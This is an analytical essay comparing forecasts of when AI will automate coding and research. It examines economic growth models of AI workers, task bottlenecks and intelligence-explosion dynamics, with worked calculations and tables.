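In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model. With median settings, it forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the comparable version of the old time-horizon method gave January 2027. About two of the five years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up its own development before it could fully automate coding. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a programming error. Slower growth in computing power and staff, counting the compute needed for experiments, and updated estimates of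 AI's progress each added about a year. None of the difference came from the definition of a superhuman coder, which was the same in both models.

The new model's main milestone is instead the *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers if it had to give up one or the other. The definition compares what all the company's AI coders produce with what all its human coders would produce without AI, and it doesn't specify a number of copies or a speed. This is a civilization-level threshold applied to one department of one company. A company could cross it with a few brilliant agents or many ordinary ones. Any time and effort lost to coordination is counted automatically, because it reduces what the agents produce.

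It is also easier to reach than the superhuman coder, so a reader shouldn't compare dates for the two. For the automated coder alone, the forecasts moved steadily earlier in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

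The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives faster progress on METR's tests as the main reason for the change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler calculation based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

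$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21\ \text{months},$$

which gives May 2028. The full model's median requirement is an uplift of 32, which would add three and a half months. The starting value matters more. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought those figures were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds almost a year.

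The August update also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, which depends on the combined output of all copies of its AI. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date. This agreement supports the date less than it appears to, because he chose which revenue level and time horizon correspond to an automated coder, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without realising it.

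Forecasters can also estimate a civilization-level date from revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that if the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion a year kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. No industry has ever grown that fast for that long, and Kokotajlo trusted this calculation less than the model. Still, the calculation places AI's economic dominance about four years after his current median for the automated coder.

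The latest forecast puts the threshold much earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. That threshold is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They had not expected anything close to that acceleration, and three months earlier even Kokotajlo's forecast had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

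They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. They describe it both as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. One copy could meet the first description, but the second would take something like a billion workers' worth of copies if "can automate" includes having enough chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is about AI research, and that progress from there to every other field may depend on data that nobody has yet collected. That seems right, and it makes the forecast for research considerably better supported than the forecast for all white-collar work.

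### The same AI, different dates

The models differ as much in what they count as in when they expect it:

| Model | Unit of the threshold | Inference | Coordination | Latest stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | One trained model that would transform growth if widely used | Assumed to be affordable | Left out | 2050 in the model; 2040 in Cotra's 2022 view |
| Direct Approach | One model's text, of a given length | Left out | Left out | About 2033 |
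| Davidson's takeoff model | Share of cognitive tasks, from 20% to 100% | Sets how much work AI does; can replace some training | A penalty on parallel research | Late 2020s or early 2030s, with updated data |
| Superhuman coder | Skill, number and speed of coding agents | Fixed at 5% of one company's compute | Mostly left out | December 2031, in the December 2025 model |
| Automated coder | Combined output of one company's AI coders | Whatever the company can run | Counts against output | November 2027 to January 2030 |

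The choice of unit can greatly change a forecast. Suppose that in January 2028 an AI can do an AI company's coding as well as the company's best engineers, at the same cost and speed, that it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. A forecaster whose target is one system that matches an engineer would give January 2028 as the date.

Lifland and Jurkovic's method for dating the superhuman coder adds the time needed to reach the required cost and speed. The dates here leave out their allowance for anything else that might be missing. Lifland's estimate of 6.9 months gives late July 2028, and FutureSearch's 13.5 months gives mid-February 2029. If AI progress is twice as fast as in 2024, both delays are halved.

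In Davidson's model, AI also reaches the threshold of performing 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2028. Reaching 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI gets there in January 2032. Davidson's best guess, which accounts for AI's help with research, is that going from 20% to 100% will take three years, which puts the date at January 2031.

| Finishing line | Date |
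|---|---|
| One AI engineer at human cost and speed | January 2028 |
| 30 times as many, each 30 times as fast | July 2028 to February 2029 |
| All cognitive tasks | January 2031 to January 2032 |

Requiring more copies of the same coder adds about a year at most to a forecast, while requiring a wider range of tasks adds three or four. But the one-year figure is for a single company's programmers. Even the work of 450,000 engineers is less than 0.05% of what a billion knowledge workers do, so a forecast of when AI will change the whole economy has to add time for more copies as well as for more tasks.

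## What economic growth models add

Economic growth models describe how output depends on the number of workers and on the tasks that machines can do. If AI copies are counted as workers, these models can convert the number of copies into a growth rate, the usual measure for a civilization-level threshold. Estimates range from a barely visible effect to output that rises without limit, mostly because economists disagree about how soon AI will do the last few tasks that need people.

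### Workers, machines and technology

The standard equation for an economy's output, $Y$, is

$$Y = A \times L^{0.7} \times K^{0.3},$$

where $L$ is the number of workers and $K$ is capital, such as machines and buildings. $A$ is *total factor productivity*, which covers everything that lets the same workers and machines produce more. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to labour and to the owners of capital. If the number of workers rises by 10%, output rises by about 7%. If workers and machines both rise by 10%, so does output.

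The same equation lets economists divide growth among its causes:

$$\text{growth} \approx \text{growth of } A + 0.7 \times \text{growth of } L + 0.3 \times \text{growth of } K.$$

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that productivity in American private business grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. If the workforce grew 1% a year and capital 3%, output would grow 2.8% a year, with productivity contributing 1.2 percentage points, labor 0.7 and capital 0.9.

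A country can use part of its output to buy more machines but not more workers. As machines pile up, each new one adds less because there are too few workers to use it, so in the long run income per person can grow only as fast as technology improves. That changes if an AI copy can replace a worker, because the country can then buy more labor ($L$) too.

### Buying workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out what follows if AI can do everything a worker can. They left technology unchanged at first:

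1. The economy saves a share $s$ of its output and spends it on AI workers, at a cost of $c$ each, and on machines.
2. Workers and machines both increase, so output increases in the same proportion.
3. The larger output pays for proportionately more workers and machines the next year.

Growth then continues without new inventions at a steady rate proportional to $s / c^{0.7}$. With US numbers, a saving rate $s$ of 20% and a cost $c$ of $15,000 per AI worker give growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth at or above that rate "explosive".

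The $15,000 comes from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and the price of an H100 chip. But it seems to be the cost of running one worker for a year, and the equation needs the cost of buying the worker outright. The same chip price plus three years of electricity gives about $38,000. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out wear because they considered it small compared with growth of 30%, but according to *GATE*, AI chips lose about 30% of their value to wear and obsolescence each year.

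The table shows how much both points matter. Its last row uses the estimate that OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of 7 million people, or about 15 people per chip. The last column assumes that other capital depreciates by 5% a year.

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if nothing wears out | Growth with wear |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | None |
| $38,000 | 16% | None |
| $15,000 | 30% | 10% |
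| $4,000 | 76% | 54% |

If the economy had to spend all its savings on replacing old chips and machines, growth would have to come from somewhere else. The argument therefore works only if AI workers are cheap. They are cheap at today's prices for the work AI can already do, but a worker that can do *every* job may need much more computing, and many jobs also need a body. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial robot costs around $100,000, though mass production could cut that a lot.

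### Why growth could keep speeding up

In that calculation, growth is fast but steady. It accelerates once technology can improve too, because ideas don't get used up. A better design helps every factory at once, unlike a new machine, which helps only the factory that has it.

Suppose an economy doubles its workers, its machines and its research spending. Doubling the workers and machines alone would double output. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by a factor of $2^{0.32}$, or about 1.25. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The economy can now pay for 2.5 times as many workers, machines and researchers as at the start, so the next doubling comes sooner. In symbols,

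$$\frac{dY}{dt} \propto Y^{1.32},$$

and each doubling takes about 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes eight and the third 6.4. The whole endless series fits into about 50 years, at which point the equation gives infinite output. A real economy would run into some limit before then.

Some inputs, such as land, can't be doubled. Growth still speeds up as long as doubling everything money can buy raises output at least 1.6-fold.

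A similar feedback loop may have operated for most of history. More food meant more people, and more people meant more ideas, including ideas for growing food. Growth sped up over thousands of years until around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. On this account, AI would restart the process by making the size of the workforce depend on output again. Erdil and Besiroglu find this moderately convincing, but some economists think that institutions such as courts and property rights explain more of the history of growth, and a billion AI workers wouldn't necessarily improve those institutions.

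### Objections that have little to do with AI's abilities

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen, and judged each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it. On regulation, they point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers in the early industrial revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, which the government had abandoned by the 1840s. The comparison isn't very close, because a data centre is harder to move secretly than a blueprint.

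They estimate that the world could build on about 100 times as much land as it does now and use about 1,000 times as much energy. If resource use rose in step with output, output could grow 100-fold before land ran out. At 30% a year that would take 17 or 18 years, so land would eventually stop explosive growth but wouldn't prevent it from starting. How fast people can build factories and power stations is a more pressing limit. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for a long time and by about 15% in its best years, half the 30% rate, although AI would be helping with the construction.

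Another objection is that demand may not keep up with output. Doubling the number of people roughly doubles output, because the new people want the same things as the old ones. AI workers would have to make far more for the same number of people, who may not want ten times as much of what they already buy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that if everyone in a country lived like its richest residents, output would be many times higher with no new technology. This reply is good for the first tenfold increase but weaker for later ones.

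If each of the nine objections to explosive growth had an independent 10% chance of being right, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are related, since very capable AI would help with most of these problems at once. They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

### The tasks that are left

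All of this assumes that an AI worker can do every job, and economists' most common objection is about what happens when it can't. In *task-based* models, production consists of many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Acemoglu and Restrepo built the best-known version. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI in Aghion, Jones and Jones's version can in principle make growth explode by automating research, but in practice the sectors that are hardest to improve hold growth back.

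Imagine an insurance company with 100 employees. Every claim takes an hour of paperwork and an hour of inspecting a damaged house, so 50 people do each. Now an AI does all the paperwork for free. If the 50 clerks can't become inspectors, the company settles as many claims as before. If they can, it has 100 inspectors and settles twice as many. Running a billion copies of the AI wouldn't increase either total, because a person still has to spend an hour inspecting the house for each claim.

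Two tasks are *strict complements* when more of one can't make up for less of the other. If all the tasks in an economy are strict complements and AI does half of them at no cost, output at most doubles. If AI does 90% of them, output rises at most tenfold.

Most tasks are less rigidly linked. The company could use its free paperwork to study photographs in place of some inspections. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily buyers switch between tasks in this way. If paperwork gets 10% cheaper relative to inspections and the company uses about 3% more of it per inspection, σ is 0.3. σ is 0 for strict complements. When σ is 1, buyers switch just enough to keep each task's share of their spending constant as prices change.

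Let $f$ be the share of tasks that AI *can't* do. With unlimited free AI on all the others, output rises by a factor of

$$f^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, and by only

$$f^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

if they can't. (The first is the formula Tadepalli uses for AI research.)

| σ | Half automated, workers move | Half automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay |
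|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | No change | 10 times | No change |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 8 times | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The economic gain from automating 90% of tasks can be anywhere from zero to 10,000-fold, so economists who agree about what AI will be able to do could still disagree this much about growth.

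### How strong the bottlenecks are

Nobody has measured σ between all the tasks in an economy. Economists have often measured it between capital and labour, and nearly always get a value below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range from 0.45 to 0.87, and Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ between tasks, though they argue that estimates for capital and labour are too high for this purpose. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks, and the usual estimates count both as substitution.

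If σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on something as it becomes abundant. Computers fit this pattern. Computing power has become much cheaper, and the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive.

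This is good evidence about AI that, like computers, does some tasks and leaves the rest to people. It doesn't apply to AI that does every task, since no scarce human tasks would then remain. Even AI that does only some tasks might do better than computers have, because it can help redesign a job to avoid the steps that need a person.

With σ at 0.3, the gains from partial automation are small. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for half of all paid labour, roughly the part done at a computer, would raise output by just under a fifth. They assume that nobody changes jobs. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the number of people doing them, the gain would be nearly 50%.

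Bottlenecks also delay most of the growth until automation is nearly complete. Suppose σ is 0.5, workers move freely, and AI takes over one more percentage point of tasks each year. The first point adds 2% to output. Going from 50% to 51% adds 4%, from 90% to 91% adds 23%, and from 95% to 96% adds 56%. Growth doesn't pass 30% a year until only about 8% of tasks are left to automate.

Jones and Tonetti simulate this with research included, so that automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. They ran the model with two rates of machine improvement:

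- If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth speeds up very slowly and reaches 2.5% a year in 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

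In the slower case, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether 3% of tasks are never automated or all of them eventually are. After that, growth explodes if all tasks are automated, and otherwise falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at their work. A forecaster therefore couldn't tell from decades of growth figures whether the last tasks would be automated.

Critics mostly accept this structure but question how fast automation will proceed. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than either case allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement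 to bottlenecks.

That criticism is strong, because Jones and Tonetti base their automation speeds on tractors, spreadsheets and other machines that each did a few tasks, and people had to invent a new machine for each further task. A model that learns many tasks in one training run could automate tasks much faster than the computer industry ever did. But their account of how much the last few tasks matter doesn't depend on the speed of automation.

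### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model includes task bottlenecks and divides compute between training AI and running digital workers. Training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and the digital workers raise output. Part of the extra output pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute.

The share of tasks that AI can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose, using the requirements in Davidson's model, that AI can do 10% of tasks until effective training compute reaches 10³² FLOP, and all of them at 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase in training compute between those levels then adds 22.5 percentage points, so a model trained with 10³⁴ FLOP can do 55% of tasks.

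GATE counts digital workers separately for each task, because harder tasks need more compute per worker. A model can also attempt tasks slightly beyond its training by using extra inference. If 100 times the inference makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute, the 10³⁴ model can do 77.5% of tasks instead of 55%. On the hardest of the added tasks, the same chips support only a hundredth as many workers as they would with a model large enough not to need the extra inference. So in GATE, there can be a period when AI is able to do a task but does only a small share of that work.

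Epoch AI's users can set σ anywhere below 1, and can choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks at once or never work again. The model divides the compute as well as possible between training and running. Its results are extreme:

- Investment in computing rises above 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*.
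- The best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, compared with $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project, which was to run over several years.
- The default scenario has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, a figure that startled the hosts of a podcast on the model, Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

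The first two follow from how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so a machine that could do all their work would justify almost any investment. GATE also assumes a single planner who invests on behalf of everyone, collects all the benefits of research and, in the basic version, is certain that full automation is coming. Real investors don't have that certainty, and competitors would take much of their profit. Optional settings make the planner uncertain about automation and make it undervalue research, and both changes reduce investment.

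Nobody invested $25 trillion in 2025, so the 2027 figure is weak evidence about automation itself. Epoch AI doesn't present GATE's results as its forecasts.

Some of GATE's other simplifications matter more for the long run. It ranks tasks only by difficulty, so it treats plumbing as just a harder task than bookkeeping, and enough training compute automates both. It has no separate cost for robots and no shortage of training data, which probably makes automation too fast. It also leaves out AI's contribution to research outside computing, which makes growth too slow. Epoch AI omitted this partly because including it would often make output infinite, which the model can't handle.

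### Copies and tasks together

OpenAI's 7 million digital workers of late 2025 would add 0.2% to the world's workforce of about 3.5 billion, which would raise world output by about 0.14% under the standard growth equation. Matching the human workforce would take 500 times as many digital workers, and only if each could do every job. At tenfold annual growth, their number would reach that level in about 2.7 years.

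The next table shows world output, as a multiple of what people produce without AI, for different numbers of AI copies and different ranges of tasks they can do. The calculations assume that σ is 0.5, that people can move freely to the tasks AI can't do, and that machines and technology stay the same.

| Digital workers | AI can do 30% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
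| 7 million | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| 700 million | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 70 billion | 1.6 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 700 billion | 1.6 | 20 | 41 |

The columns are identical in the top two rows because, while digital workers are scarce, they have plenty to do within their 30% of tasks, and people move to the rest. In this model, a wider range of abilities adds nothing until there are about 1.5 billion digital workers. After that, the range matters more and more. In the first column, a hundredfold increase in digital workers, from 7 billion to 700 billion, raises output by only 6%.

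Growth models represent what one AI system can do as the share of tasks automated, and the number of copies as a quantity of labour. A forecast of growth needs both, and which one limits growth can change within a few years. With 7 million AI workers, the limit is the number of copies. If that number grew tenfold each year, the share of tasks automated would become the limit within three years, unless AI had learned to do much more by then.

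If people can't change jobs easily, the task share matters sooner. Clerks whose work AI has taken over would add nothing elsewhere, and much of the new labour would replace existing labour instead of adding to it.

The table also shows that a temporary burst of growth can meet a growth-rate threshold. Suppose AI stays at 30% of tasks while the number of copies grows tenfold a year. In the year when copies increase from 700 million to 7 billion, output grows by 36%, which passes the 30% threshold. Output grows by 6% the next year and by less than 1% the year after. Economists call this a *level effect*, a one-time rise in output rather than a lasting rise in growth. The world would be about 65% richer, roughly what 17 years of ordinary growth would bring, and few people would compare that to the industrial revolution. A growth threshold should therefore specify how long the growth has to last.

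### Growth so far

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The low figures mostly come from estimates of how generative AI affects particular tasks. Acemoglu expects it to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists 0.25 to 0.6 points for an OECD study and 30 for the GATE model.

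These forecasts aren't all about the same technology, so the range overstates the disagreement. A growth model from the research organisation RAND keeps the economics the same and changes only the AI. In one version AI remains a tool that people use, and in the other it can replace workers completely. The economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average in the second version, with a median difference of 2.6 points.

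American economic growth per person has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Even in the rapid-progress scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median economist forecasts growth of 3.5% a year. That would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' main forecast.

Ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence against the more dramatic models, because most of them predict it. By the tokens-per-task measure, worldwide AI use is equivalent to between 2 and 21 million workers. Under the standard equation, that would add between 0.04% and 0.4% to world output over several years, and growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. The top of the range is harder to believe for a single country, because the effect would be impossible to miss. If all 21 million worked in the United States,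 they would add 13% to its workforce and almost 9% to its output.

Jones and Tonetti's faster case is easier to test. Growth in that simulation starts at 4.2% a year, so an economy growing at half that rate isn't on that path yet. By 2030 the two cases should be easy to tell apart, with growth a little over 2% in the slower case and above 6% in the faster one.

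## Research as a test of what many copies can do

Seven million AI workers would barely affect the world economy. But the world has only about ten million researchers, and the leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people. If copies of an AI could do research, they would outnumber the people in some fields long before they made a visible difference to the economy. A large collective effect could therefore appear first in research, especially AI research.

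### How fast research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They measure *AI research effort* as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could match the contribution of all running AI systems. The cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year, by their estimate, and the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers can grow

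$$10 \times 2.5 = 25\text{-fold a year.}$$

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the AI growth rate of 2,400% a year 600 times faster, which compares the percentages. Measured in doublings, it is about 80 times faster. At 2,400% a year, 100,000 AI researchers would grow to ten million in about 17 months.

The calculation assumes that all gains go toward adding researchers rather than making them better. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this makes 25 an underestimate, because an operator can run fewer, smarter models whenever that is more productive. They give the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that four strong players had suggested.

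The figure of 25 could also be too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse base the tenfold fall in cost partly on growth in effective training compute of about tenfold a year, which developers could use to train smaller models of the same ability. But they explain in a footnote that halving a language model's running cost this way takes four times the effective training compute. Tenfold growth would then make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year, and research effort would grow about eightfold. The rest of their evidence is falling prices, but prices can fall faster than the computing each copy needs. At eightfold growth, getting from 100,000 researchers to ten million takes a little over two years instead of 17 months, so the argument doesn't depend much on which figure is right.

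### From researchers to ideas

More researchers don't produce proportionately more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate, $S$ is the number of researchers and α is a constant. λ is the parallelization exponent, and β measures how much harder research gets as knowledge grows. Values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, for the whole economy, come from work by Bloom and colleagues. With these values, once technology has doubled, the same number of researchers improves it a fifth as fast in percentage terms, and restoring the old rate takes about nine times as many researchers.

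Steady growth is possible only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. If $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology and $g_S$ that of researchers, this means

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_S.$$

With $g_S$ at 4%, technology improves by 1.25% a year. To fit a century of such progress into a decade, research effort must jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow 40% a year, for a total increase of about 600-fold. If λ is 0.5, the initial jump must be 100-fold and the total increase about 2,900-fold. The 40% growth rate stays the same because past growth fixes the ratio of λ to β. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort increases ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, far more than either total.

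The form of the equation matters far more than λ. The economist Philip Trammell pointed out to MacAskill and Moorhouse that AI researchers might do the easily divided work first and then have to wait for experiments that can only happen one after another. One way to represent this is to let progress depend on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Multiplying the number of researchers by ten million then speeds up progress 13-fold. Under the original equation, it speeds up progress almost 180,000-fold before ideas start getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with the logarithm, their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

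### When progress speeds itself up

Research on AI differs from other research because better AI software lets the same chips run more researchers. Suppose AI does all the work, the stock of chips is fixed, and $A$ is now the efficiency of AI software. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies, so $S = kA$ for some constant $k$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

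If λ is greater than β, software progress keeps speeding up without any new chips. If λ is less than β, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Economists often write the condition for speeding up as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the photocopier as an example of a feedback loop that didn't last. Having the first copier presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next one a little faster, but the effect died out almost at once.

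*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 and are based on past progress in three subfields of AI research. Human researchers made that progress, and a common value of λ for them is 0.7, which implies a β of about 0.58 if $r$ is 1.2 and 0.37 if $r$ is 1.9. β describes how hard the problems are, so it should stay the same when copies take over the work, but λ may change. The early experiments with swarms of agents suggest a λ between 0.5 and 0.7.

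| $r$ for human researchers | If λ for copies is 0.7 | If λ for copies is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Each doubling of efficiency takes 8% less time than the last | Each doubling takes 6% more time |
| 1.9 | Each doubling takes 21% less time | Each doubling takes 9% less time |

With the lower estimate of $r$, λ determines whether there is an explosion. But the two outcomes in that row would be hard to tell apart for the first few doublings. λ for copies could also be higher than 0.7. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the apparent loss from adding human researchers to a fall in their average ability, and adding copies doesn't lower average ability. Ord, who measured λ for swarms, told Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

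Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look at better researchers instead of more of them. They measure a model's ability in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If $r$ is 1, those points have to double research effort for the pace to hold, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. The gain per point was therefore at most

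$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%.$$

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion has less room for error than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If $r$ is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold falls to about 8%, and 9% would exceed it. But the fourfold figure is almost certainly too high. A true gain of 1.2-fold, the top of METR's measured range, would come to only about 1% per point.

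### Eighteen times the researchers

Chips are the best-documented case of ideas getting harder to find. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping it going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

Genewein and colleagues reply that an 18-fold increase is small for AI. A country that wants 18 times as many chip designers has to educate them, which takes decades. A company with enough chips could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by pausing other work, or within weeks if it had to install new hardware. If it diverted no chips from other uses, an 18-fold increase would take a little over a year, because effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that part of that growth comes from higher spending.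 They estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase for the same money would take about two years.

This reply is strong for the part of research that consists of thinking, but taking it literally leads to absurd results. An 18-fold increase in chip researchers over about 45 years means their number grew less than 7% a year. If it grew tenfold a year instead, the steady-growth formula implies that chips would improve more than 30 times as fast, with transistor counts doubling about every three weeks, and nobody can refit a chip factory in that time. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit their reply to cognitive work, and note that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

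### Chips for experiments

AI research needs chips, though not factories or test tubes, because testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds compute to the idea-production equation, so that research effort depends on both the number of researchers, including copies, and the compute available for experiments. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two.

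If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Progress is then self-accelerating under the same condition as before, that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, however many copies there are. Progress then speeds up only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

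Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024, as computing got much cheaper compared with salaries. They got 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. But the largest models also grew enormously in that time, so an experiment at close to full size needed far more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

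The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for 2024, with 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

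Researchers can also get around the limit by learning from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to extrapolate from small runs as fixed, but many capable copies might improve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about all of science. If experiments are scarce and thinking is plentiful, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results.

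That doesn't help if the improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress so far has mostly benefited the largest training runs. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useful only up to the size of run that a company could afford. A million AI researchers could then discover algorithms that need far more chips than are available, and AI would still stop improving until somebody built more.

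### What AI research looked like in 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI that tests most of the steps in a research project at once. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with a recent paper's method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper.

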